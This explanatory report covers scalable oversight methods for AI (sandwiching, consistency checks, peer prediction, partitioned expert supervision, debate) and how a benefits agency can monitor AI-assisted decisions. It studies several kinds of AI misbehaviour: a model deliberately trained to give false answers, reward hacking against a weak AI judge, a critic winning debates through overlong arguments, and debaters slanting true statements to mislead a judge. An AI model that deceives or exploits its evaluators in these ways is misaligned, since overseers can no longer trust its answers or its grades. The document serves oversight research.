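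## Scalable oversight: judging answers that people cannot check

Researchers on scalable oversight study cases in which people can never check an AI's answer themselves because they lack the knowledge or the time. A hospital has an easier problem when it wants to know which cancers its radiologists missed, because it can find out by waiting two years for its cancer register.

Most of this research aims to make future AI systems safe to train, but some deployers already use systems whose answers they cannot check. For example, a community health worker may have no way to tell whether a language model's advice about a rare disease is right.

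### Sandwiching: testing a method on answers the experimenters know

If nobody can check an AI's answers, nobody can easily tell whether a method for supervising it works. Researchers usually get around this with sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. They choose a task at which the AI is better than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts then use the method to try to get reliable answers from the AI without the experts' help. Finally, the researchers check how well the non-experts did, using the experts or an answer key. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) measures success by how close non-expert supervision comes to expert supervision.

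In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried the simplest possible method, letting people chat with the AI and make up their own minds. One group answered specialised exam questions. Another had five minutes to answer questions about a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read.

| Share of answers that were right | Exam questions | Questions on a long story |
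|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| AI alone, with the best of several prompts | 66% | 67% |
| People with the AI | 75% | 77% |
| Estimate for experts, or for readers with no time limit | 90% | 94% |

People working with the AI did better than people alone or the AI alone, but the experiment was easier than real supervision. Participants saw the right answer after each question, so they could learn when to trust the AI. The researchers also left out one person from each group who had done better alone than the AI.

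Access to the AI made people more accurate and more confident. On the exam questions, when the group's combined confidence in an answer reached 99%, the answer was right only 81% of the time. A deployer therefore could not have used the group's confidence to decide which answers were safe to act on.

### Consistency checks: finding answers that cannot all be right

If two answers contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, even if nobody knows which. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this into a general test. The tester finds cases whose right answers must be related in a known way, then looks for AI answers that break the relation. For example, if two defendants are identical except that one has committed an additional crime, the one with the additional crime should not be more likely to get bail.

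Fluri and colleagues took the records of 1,560 real suspects and made ten variants of each, five with a worse record and five with a better one. They asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, now several generations old, whether each person should get bail. In one case the model refused bail to a suspect but granted it when the researchers added another crime to his record.

They found contradictions for 78 of the suspects, or 5%. Only ten of these switched outright between yes and no, and the rest involved an answer of "undecided". Even if all 78 count, they show only that at least 78 of the 17,160 answers, or about 0.5%, were wrong. The true error rate could be far higher, because a model can be wrong without contradicting itself.

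A consistency check therefore has perfect specificity if the rule behind it has no exceptions, but its sensitivity is unknown. It can miss even large, systematic errors. For example, Robodebt's averaging would have passed a check that, for the same reported earnings, a higher annual income never produces a smaller debt.

The number of contradictions a tester finds also depends on which inputs they try. Fluri and colleagues tested a model that predicts whether a court will find a human rights violation. Rewording a randomly chosen fact changed its prediction only in borderline cases. But when they reworded the fact the model weighted most heavily, half of its "no violation" predictions changed.

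Removing one kind of contradiction may not remove others. GPT-4 often gave probabilities for an event and its opposite that did not add up to 100%. In 10.9% of these pairs, the total was off by more than 20 percentage points. Instructing the model to consider the opposite question reduced this to 2.9%. But rewording a question then changed the model's forecast by more than 20 points in 17.3% of cases, up from 12.5%. If a vendor has tuned its model to pass a published set of checks, a deployer will learn more from checks that the vendor has not seen.

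### Peer prediction: scoring answers by what they reveal about others

Economists devised peer prediction to reward people for honest answers when nobody knows the right ones. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models. Several models answer the same question, and another model, the predictor, estimates how likely one of them was to give the answer it gave. The predictor makes this estimate twice, before and after reading a different model's answer. The model whose answer it read receives the score

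log P(other answer | this answer) − log P(other answer).

The score is positive if reading this answer made the other one easier to predict. Honest answers should help predict each other because they depend on the same facts.

If two honest models each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, with independent mistakes, they agree in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases. If "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand, reading a "yes" from the first model should raise the predictor's probability of a "yes" from the second from 50% to 68%. The first model gains log₂(0.68/0.50) = 0.44 points if the second agrees and loses 0.64 if it does not.

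| What the first model does | How often it agrees with an honest model | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Answers honestly | 68% | +0.10 |
| Answers at random | 50% | −0.10 |
| Gives the opposite of what it believes | 32% | −0.30 |

Honest answers score best, even though nobody has looked up the correct answer. But two models that both give the opposite of what they believe also agree 68% of the time, so each would average +0.10 when scored against the other. Two models that learned the same falsehood from the same web pages would also score well, just as two human reviewers can agree because they read the same faulty summary.

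Qiu and colleagues trained a model to deceive, using 50,000 false answers. They then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores, using a predictor about one sixtieth of its size. The retraining restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than asking a much larger model to judge the answers directly. Using a weak predictor may help because it can't work out the answer by itself and has to rely on what it reads, so a false answer does more damage to its predictions.

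The results were weaker when the researchers compared an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model. The honest copy scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on which models they paired, where chance would give 50%. In a test with four copies, one predictor favoured the deceptive answers once at least two copies were deceptive. A smaller predictor did better, giving inconsistent results only when three were deceptive. A deployer who scores several models from one supplier would have little protection if the models all shared a fault.

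### Partial expert knowledge: "this is not a heart condition"

A hospital may have nobody who can confirm an AI's diagnosis of a complicated illness, but a cardiologist may still be able to rule out heart disease. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, show how to estimate an AI's accuracy from judgments like the cardiologist's.

Suppose the AI chooses between K possible diagnoses, each from a different specialty. For each patient, the hospital picks one specialist at random and asks whether the illness belongs to their field. A "yes" identifies the correct diagnosis, and a "no" rules out one wrong diagnosis. Because the choice of specialist is random, each of the K − 1 wrong diagnoses is equally likely to be the one ruled out.

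If the AI is right, its diagnosis is never the one the specialist rules out. If the AI is wrong, the specialist rules out its diagnosis one time in K − 1. So if A is the AI's accuracy and x is the share of its diagnoses that specialists rule out, counting only the cases where they answered "no",

x = (1 − A) / (K − 1), and therefore A = 1 − (K − 1)x.

If there are four possible diagnoses and specialists rule out 10% of an AI's answers, the AI is right in 1 − 3 × 0.10 = 70% of cases. Yin and colleagues write the same formula as A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2), where A is the AI's accuracy, K is the number of possible diagnoses, x is the share of answers ruled out, and q = 1 − x.

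Each "no" contains less information than a full diagnosis, so the hospital needs 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many cases to get an equally precise estimate, where K is the number of options and A is the AI's accuracy. That is about 3.9 times as many for an AI that is right 70% of the time with four options, and 71 times as many for one that is right 20% of the time with 16 options.

Yin and colleagues tested the formula with GPT-5 nano on questions from a medical licensing exam. Using 300 ruled-out options in each of three runs, they estimated the model's accuracy at 92.7% on average, the same figure they got with the full answer key. However, no specialists took part, and the researchers generated the "no" answers from the key. The experiment therefore confirms the algebra but does not show how often a real cardiologist wrongly rules out heart disease.

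Such mistakes matter because the formula multiplies them. If the AI is always right but 2% of the specialists' "no" answers rule out the true diagnosis, its estimated accuracy will be 94% with four options and only 70% with 16.

A hospital can reduce this problem by applying the method to doctors' final diagnoses, with and without AI advice, and looking only at the difference between the two groups. If specialists work without seeing the AI's output and make the same share of mistakes in both groups, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by 1 − Km, where K is the number of options and m is the share of "no" answers that are mistaken. With four options and m at 2%, the measured difference is 92% of the true difference.

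The method also needs a list of separate possible answers, only one of which is right. Some patients have an illness that belongs to two specialties, and Yin and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails when the truth is ambiguous.

### Debate: two models argue before a judge

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018, a method in which two AI models argue for different answers and a person or a weaker model decides which answer is right. A debater gains by pointing out a flaw in its opponent's argument, so the judge may be able to settle a complicated question by checking only the disputed point.

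Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) give an example in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of the 99 papers on a subject support it, and one debater states that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so the debater has misreported at least 17 of the 66. The opponent has about a one in four chance of exposing the lie by checking one of the 66 at random, and about a 95% chance by checking ten.

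If the debater instead states that 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, a single false report could change the result, and the opponent may have to check all 50. Li and colleagues propose rules that let the opponent win by showing that an argument is this fragile. Their proof that honest debaters win treats the human judge's view of each paper as the truth. If judges tend to misread a certain kind of study, the debate can reach the wrong conclusion even when both debaters follow the rules.

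Experiments with human judges are encouraging but small. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The share who chose correctly rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements instead, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance.

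The percentages for debate fit a group of 92 judges, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 were right afterwards. The later result is not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The judges probably did worse than guessing at first because about half of them, by design, held a false belief about the general topic. The experiment is therefore better evidence that debate can correct misconceptions than that it makes people reliable judges.

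Debate does not consistently help weaker AI judges. In the same research, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0% with debate, but the drop was not statistically significant.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for such mixed results. They tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual puzzles. The stronger model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and the weaker model judged whether it was right. In three pairs, the judge's verdicts were better with the critic than with the proposer alone, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. The critic made no difference in the other two pairs.

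The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked its objections instead of just summarising them. Further rounds of argument added almost nothing. A deployer could therefore have a second AI write a single objection to each recommendation. But the deployer would first need some cases with known answers to test whether the critic is better than its staff at spotting mistakes.

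### Debate as a training signal

Developers can also use debate to train a model. They often reward a model for answers that an AI judge approves. This may lead to reward hacking, in which the model learns to exploit the judge's weaknesses instead of giving better answers.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on maths problems with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6%. Accuracy then fell while the judge's approval kept rising, so a developer who could see only the approval would have thought the model was still improving. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed high for much longer. Rewarding the model for matching an answer key gave a peak of 77.3%.

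Finding those peaks required an answer key. In a field without one, a developer would not know when to stop training, so the slower decline matters more than the extra two percentage points.

The critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs its objections grew longer, and it won almost every debate because the judge favoured lengthy arguments. Limiting objections to 150 words solved this, but Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that a short limit can prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error.

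### True but selective arguments

A debater can give accurate evidence for the right answer and still mislead the judge about something else. Suppose two models debate whether an asylum applicant's account of an arrest fits the evidence about her country, and a caseworker judges the debate. The winning model correctly argues that the account fits, but it chooses true details that make her seem forgetful. The caseworker may then doubt the rest of her claim.

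Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) analyse this possibility mathematically in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*. In their model of debate, an opponent can successfully challenge a statement only if it is wrong by more than a set tolerance. A debater can therefore slant many statements slightly in the same direction without losing. The information these slants convey about an unrelated question can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

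Holland and colleagues suggest letting the opponent look for slants that persist over several rounds. Their analysis measures how much information the debate conveys, not how people respond to it, so it does not show how strongly a real caseworker would be affected. A judge who checks only whether the winning answer is right would miss the problem.

### Do the test tasks resemble the real ones?

Researchers have mostly tested these methods on exam questions, programming and mathematics, where they can look up the answers, but they propose to use them on tasks where nobody can. Kenton and colleagues, for example, chose maths so that they could measure reward hacking, but the uses they have in mind include summarising long documents, open-ended research and trade-offs between values. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that people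 struggle, by definition, to evaluate performance on tasks that need scalable oversight, which makes it hard to verify that a method works on them.

The main reply is that repeated success on tasks that resemble the real ones can justify trusting a method. Bowman and colleagues want methods that succeed on the first attempt, without feedback from experts, across many tasks and with increasingly capable models. It would be reasonable to expect a method that did this to work on the next task as well.

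Consistency checks depend least on this reply, since a contradiction is a mistake in any field. Fluri and colleagues demonstrated this with Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any human, so people cannot reliably judge its assessment of a position. If a board has no pawns and castling is no longer possible, rotating or mirroring it makes no difference to the game. Yet in some positions this changed the program's estimate of a player's winning chances by as much as 69 percentage points. Errors this large were rare, but a beginner could recognise them. The formula for partial expert knowledge is also valid in any field where its assumptions hold.

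Peer prediction provides the clearest evidence that success may not carry over. Qiu and colleagues measured the correlation between its scores and accuracy in different subjects, where 1 would be a perfect correlation and 0 would mean no relation.

| Subject | Correlation between score and accuracy |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.80 |
| All science and technical subjects | 0.66 |
| All other subjects | 0.33 |
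| Humanities | 0.02 |
| General knowledge | −0.56 |

The method worked well on mathematics, but in general knowledge, higher scores went with lower accuracy. Qiu and colleagues suspect this is because models start from more similar assumptions in technical subjects. Decisions about asylum or child protection probably have more in common with the humanities than with mathematics, so deployers in those fields should not rely on the results from technical subjects.

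The evidence on debate is harder to interpret. Elasky and colleagues' review of earlier experiments found that debate helped most when only the debaters could read the source text, and less when the judge could read it too. Some of the benefit therefore came from finding relevant passages rather than from better judgement. This weakens the case for using debate to supervise an AI whose reasoning nobody can follow. But a caseworker with no time to read a 50-page transcript is much like the judge who could not see the text, and a critic that quotes a missing passage could help. Elasky and colleagues only hypothesise that their own results extend to fields without automatic checks.

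*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI developer using scalable oversight methods such as these in production, so deployers cannot yet learn much from routine use.

When the correct answer becomes known later, a deployer can test the method on old cases. A hospital could have two models debate mammograms from several years ago, ask radiologists to judge the debates, and compare their verdicts with the cancers diagnosed since. It could also check whether the verdicts become less accurate as the cases get harder. A deployer can't run this test when experts have different standards. If two models debated whether a chatbot must always remind patients that it is an AI, the deployer would learn which argument the judge found more convincing, but no later event would reveal whether the judge was right.

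## Combining the signals into a monitoring plan

A deployer can combine several of these signals, but it has to prepare before the AI goes live. Suppose a benefits agency decides 10,000 disability claims a month. An AI summarises each file and recommends granting or refusing the claim, and a caseworker decides. Caseworkers refuse 30% of claims. Before the AI was introduced, 12% of refusals and 2% of grants were wrong, which made 5% of all decisions wrong.

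### What to record from the first day

| Record | Why the agency cannot rebuild it later |
|---|---|
| Whether the caseworker saw the advice | Nobody will remember this for 10,000 claims |
| The caseworker's first view, before the advice | People cannot reliably say what they would have thought without it |
| The advice itself and the software version | The model may answer differently next time, or the supplier may have retired it |
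| The data the AI received | Live databases change, as they did in Allegheny County |
| Any appeal, its result and the reason | A bare "reversed" does not distinguish a mistake from new evidence or a concession |

The agency should ask caseworkers to write down a first view in only a random sample of claims, perhaps 200 a month. Doing so takes time and may make them more reluctant to change their view, so the agency cannot use these claims to measure how caseworkers ordinarily use the advice.

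### Withholding the advice from some claims

The agency's software could pick 5% of incoming claims at random for caseworkers to decide without the AI, much as Dane County did with half of its bail cases. If reviewers make no mistakes, the agency needs to check 1,100 decisions made with the AI and 1,100 made without it to tell a 5% error rate from an 8% one. At 200 decisions from each group every month, that would take about five and a half months.

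Withholding advice from 10% of claims instead of 5% would not speed this up, because the agency can review only a limited number of decisions. It would make measurements that cover every claim more precise. For example, the margin of error on the monthly difference in refusal rates between the groups would fall from about 4.1 percentage points to 3.0.

Some caseworkers will get AI advice even on claims where the agency withholds it, probably the hardest ones. The agency should still count those claims in the withheld group, since moving them would leave that group with easier claims. Caseworkers may also lose skills after years of working with the AI. The comparison would then show that they need the advice now, even if they would have decided just as well had the agency never bought the AI.

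An agency that does not know whether the advice helps has good reason to withhold it from some claims to find out, even though this may be unfair to those claimants. If the advice cuts the error rate from 5% to 2%, withholding it from 500 of 10,000 monthly claims causes 15 additional wrong decisions a month. If it raises the rate from 5% to 8%, giving it to the other 9,500 causes 285. The agency can reduce the withheld share once the advice has clearly proved helpful.

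Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, defend withholding a risk score from some patients even when it is known to help. Their example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. As with sepsis alerts, successful treatment distorts the records that developers use to update the score. Withholding the score from some women avoids this. Those women lose its benefit, but a badly updated score harms everyone. The researchers prove that, under their assumptions, the total harm need grow only with the two-thirds power of the population, so a population eight times as large would have four times the harm, or half as much per person.

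### Reviewing decisions that nobody appealed

The agency should choose decisions for review at random, after the caseworker has made them, so that nobody can take special care over the ones that will be reviewed. Reviewers should not see the AI's output, the caseworker's decision or the result of any appeal.

If the agency reviews 200 AI-advised decisions a month, the margin of error around a 5% error rate is 3 percentage points for one month and 0.9 for a year. To learn more about refusals, it can review equal numbers of refusals and grants, but it must then weight each group's error rate by that group's share of all decisions. If refusals make up 30% of decisions, and the error rate is 12% for refusals and 2% for grants, the true overall rate is 0.3 × 12% + 0.7 × 2% = 5%, while a plain average would give 7%.

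US unemployment offices already do this kind of review. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *1205-0245 Supporting Statement Part B*, states draw weekly random samples of denied claims from three lists: denials over past wages, denials over why the person left the job, and denials for all other reasons. *Proposed Performance Standards for Equitable Access to Unemployment Insurance* (2023), from the workers' rights group NELP, explains that investigators verify the facts in the file, obtain missing information and look for new evidence. This is a better check than rereading a file that an AI may have helped to write. NELP reports that 9% to 19% of denials each year between 2013 and 2023 were improper.

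Random review also keeps falling appeals from misleading the agency. In the example, caseworkers wrongly refuse 360 claims a month. Suppose 180 of those claimants appeal and win, but only 90 do so after the agency replaces its telephone appeals line with a long online form. Successful appeals have halved, but reviewers will still find that 12% of refusals are wrong. The number of people who go without money they are owed has risen from 180 to 270 a month.

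### An alarm rule fixed in advance

If managers test each month's results at the usual 5% significance level, they have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing has changed. They may then learn to ignore alarms. A cumulative-sum chart (CUSUM), which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, avoids this by adding up evidence over time.

The agency's chart starts at 0. The total rises by 15 each time a reviewer finds a wrong decision and falls by 1 each time a reviewer finds a right one, but never below 0. If 5% of decisions are wrong, the total tends to fall, by 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 15 = 0.2 points per review on average. If 8% are wrong, it tends to rise by 0.28. The alarm goes off when the total reaches a threshold the agency chose beforehand.

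The table gives average times for 200 reviews a month, assuming that reviewers make no mistakes and that the error rate jumps from 5% to 8% when the chart is at 0.

| Threshold | Time between false alarms | Time to detect the jump | Additional wrong decisions by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14 months | 1.4 months | about 390 |
| 150 | almost 6 years | 2.3 months | about 640 |
| 200 | 25 years | 3.2 months | about 900 |

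Less accurate reviewers make detection much slower. If they catch 70% of wrong decisions and wrongly flag 10% of right ones, the jump raises their flag rate only from 13% to 14.8%. A chart designed for those rates, with a false alarm about every six years, would take almost eight months to detect the jump. By then the agency would have made about 2,200 additional wrong decisions.

The chart also depends on the 5% baseline being accurate. Its total tends to rise whenever more than one decision in 16 (6.25%) is wrong, so if the true rate was 7% all along, the chart will eventually give an alarm even though nothing has changed. Measuring the baseline to within a percentage point takes about 2,000 reviews.

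An alarm means that errors have probably increased, but the AI may not be the cause. If errors have also risen in the withheld group, harder claims or new staff are more likely causes. The agency should decide beforehand who will make this comparison and who can switch the AI off.

A small office that can review only 20 decisions a month would take almost two years to detect the jump with a threshold of 150. Ten such offices using the same software could share a chart and detect a software fault as quickly as the large agency. But if the error rate rose to 8% at only one office, the shared rate would be 5.3%, too low for the chart to detect reliably, so each office also needs to check its own results.

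Charting the AI's predictions instead of the caseworkers' decisions is harder, because the advice can change the outcome. In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) simulated this problem for software that predicts which patients will return to hospital. A chart that ignored the effect of doctors' responses was sometimes the fastest to detect a fault and sometimes one of the slowest. Assigning follow-up appointments partly at random sped up detection when the fault affected the treatment doctors seldom chose, because it produced more data on that treatment, but slowed detection when the fault affected the usual treatment.

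### Getting more from a few careful reviews

An AI grader could rate every decision cheaply, but its ratings will contain mistakes. In *Prediction-Powered Inference*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) use a small set of reliable labels to correct a large set of AI ratings. For the agency, the estimate is

error rate = F − (f − y),

where F is the share of unreviewed decisions that the grader flags, f is the share it flags among reviewed decisions, and y is the share of reviewed decisions that the reviewers found wrong.

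Suppose reviewers find 10 wrong decisions among 200, and the grader flags 8 of those and 4 of the right ones. The grader's flag rate, f, is then 6%, while the true error rate, y, is 5%, so the grader overestimates the error rate by one percentage point. If it flags 7% of the other 9,300 AI-advised decisions, subtracting that point gives a corrected error rate of 6%.

The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(V₁/200 + V₂/9,300),

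where V₁ is the variance of the difference between the grader's and the reviewers' verdicts, counting "wrong" as 1 and "right" as 0, and V₂ is the variance of the grader's verdicts. Here the margin is about 2.5 percentage points, compared with 3.0 for the reviews alone. The grader has made 200 reviews as informative as about 300.

A poor grader can make the estimate worse. One that catches 70% of errors and flags 10% of right decisions would widen the margin to 4.5 points, because its false alarms outnumber the real errors. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by adjusting how much weight the ratings get. The best weight for this grader would be about a quarter, which would bring the margin down to 2.8 points. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds that corrected AI ratings have the largest advantage over human review when about half the answers are right, which is far from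 the agency's situation.

The correction works whatever mistakes the grader makes, provided the reviewers are correct and the decisions they review are a random sample of the ones the agency wants to know about. A grader may make different mistakes on claims decided with and without advice, as Fiedler found when comparing two models, so the agency should calculate the correction separately for each group.

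Two other methods use even fewer new labels, but they evaluate AI models, not the caseworkers' decisions. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) presents SSME, which compares the scores that several models give the same cases. If eligible claims tend to score high and ineligible ones low, the scores form two clusters, and a few labelled cases show which is which. With 20 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled cases, SSME estimated the models' accuracy to within 1.5 percentage points on average, compared with 3.4 for the next best method. It assumes that the labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same population. Its estimates could also be wrong if every model gives a certain kind of eligible claim a low score.

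*SUDO* (Kiyasseh, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) is for new cases that differ from the old ones. The agency would take a group of new claims with similar AI scores and temporarily label them all "eligible". It would train a simple model to tell them apart from old claims known to be ineligible, then repeat this with the labels reversed. If one model does much better than the other on another set of old claims, most of the group probably belongs to one class. If they do equally well, the group is mixed and its AI scores are unreliable.

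On two AI systems for skin images, SUDO's result correlated with the share of cancerous cases in each group at 0.84 and 0.76 (ignoring the sign). SUDO identifies which scores need checking but does not give an error rate. It also needs accurate old labels. In a simulation, randomly reversing half of them cut the correlation from 0.99 to 0.33.

### Signals that share a cause

Suppose an AI grader and a human reviewer each catch 70% of wrong decisions and wrongly flag 10% of right ones. If 5% of decisions are wrong, a decision flagged by one of them has a 27% chance of being wrong. If both flag it and their mistakes are independent, the chance rises to 72%. If the reviewer always copies the grader, the chance stays at 27%, and if the reviewer copies half the time, it rises only to 36%.

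The two may agree because both have read the same AI summary. Using several AI graders may not help much either. In *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) cite an evaluation of medical advice for children in which AI graders agreed with one another more than with physicians. They also cite a test in which eight grader designs did little better than chance at detecting when someone had removed a fact from a clinical note. An agency worried about omissions in its summaries should therefore not rely on AI graders to find them.

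The agency will learn more by combining signals that draw on different evidence. Claimants who appeal know facts that may be missing from the file, and an investigator who phones a former employer gets information that neither the AI nor the caseworker had.

### When the evaluation changes the work

If the agency keeps whichever version of the AI gets the best grades, it will tend to select for mistakes that the grader misses. Abou Mrad and colleagues point out that this can happen without retraining, when a team tries many prompts and keeps the one with the best grades. In one study they cite, a new prompt reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 percentage points as scored by one AI grader, and by 13.1 as scored by another. The prompt also reduced correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model.

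They recommend comparing the old and new versions on cases the developers have never used, with assessors who do not know which version is which. Those cases lose their value once the results start to guide further changes, so the agency will need new ones.

The grader's version should also stay fixed. In an audit of three commercial tools that write medical notes, changing only the grader's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. An agency that rewrote its grader's prompt halfway through the year could mistake the resulting change in confirmed errors for a change in its decisions.

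### What the law requires

The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out deployers' duties under the EU AI Act. Those using high-risk systems must monitor them according to the supplier's instructions and keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. If they have reason to think a system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the supplier and the authorities and stop using it. They must also tell people when certain high-risk systems help make decisions about them.

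These duties do not apply yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them. The requirements for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include decisions on public benefits, now start on 2 December 2027, according to CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*. Those for AI in regulated products such as machinery start on 2 August 2028.

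Article 26 does not require a comparison group or an error rate, so how much a deployer learns may depend on the supplier's instructions. Keeping logs for six months may also not be long enough. If appeals take nine months, the agency could delete the advice before learning that the decision was wrong.

In the United States, a 2024 federal rule requires many health insurers to publish their denial rates, processing times and the share of appeals that succeed. The first reports were due on 31 March 2026, according to *Public prior authorization data short on insight* (Becker's Hospital Review). Insurers report totals across all services, so the figures cannot show whether decisions made with AI are worse than others.

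According to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), Medicare Advantage insurers may not base a decision about medical need on software that ignores the patient's circumstances, and a health professional must review any denial based on medical need. KFF also reports that California requires insurers to assess their AI tools periodically for accuracy and reliability, and that Texas lets its insurance commissioner inspect them at any time. RISE's *AI health insurance laws* reports that seven states set new rules in 2026, most of which take effect on 1 January 2027. KFF mentions no state that requires insurers to compare decisions made with and without their AI tools.
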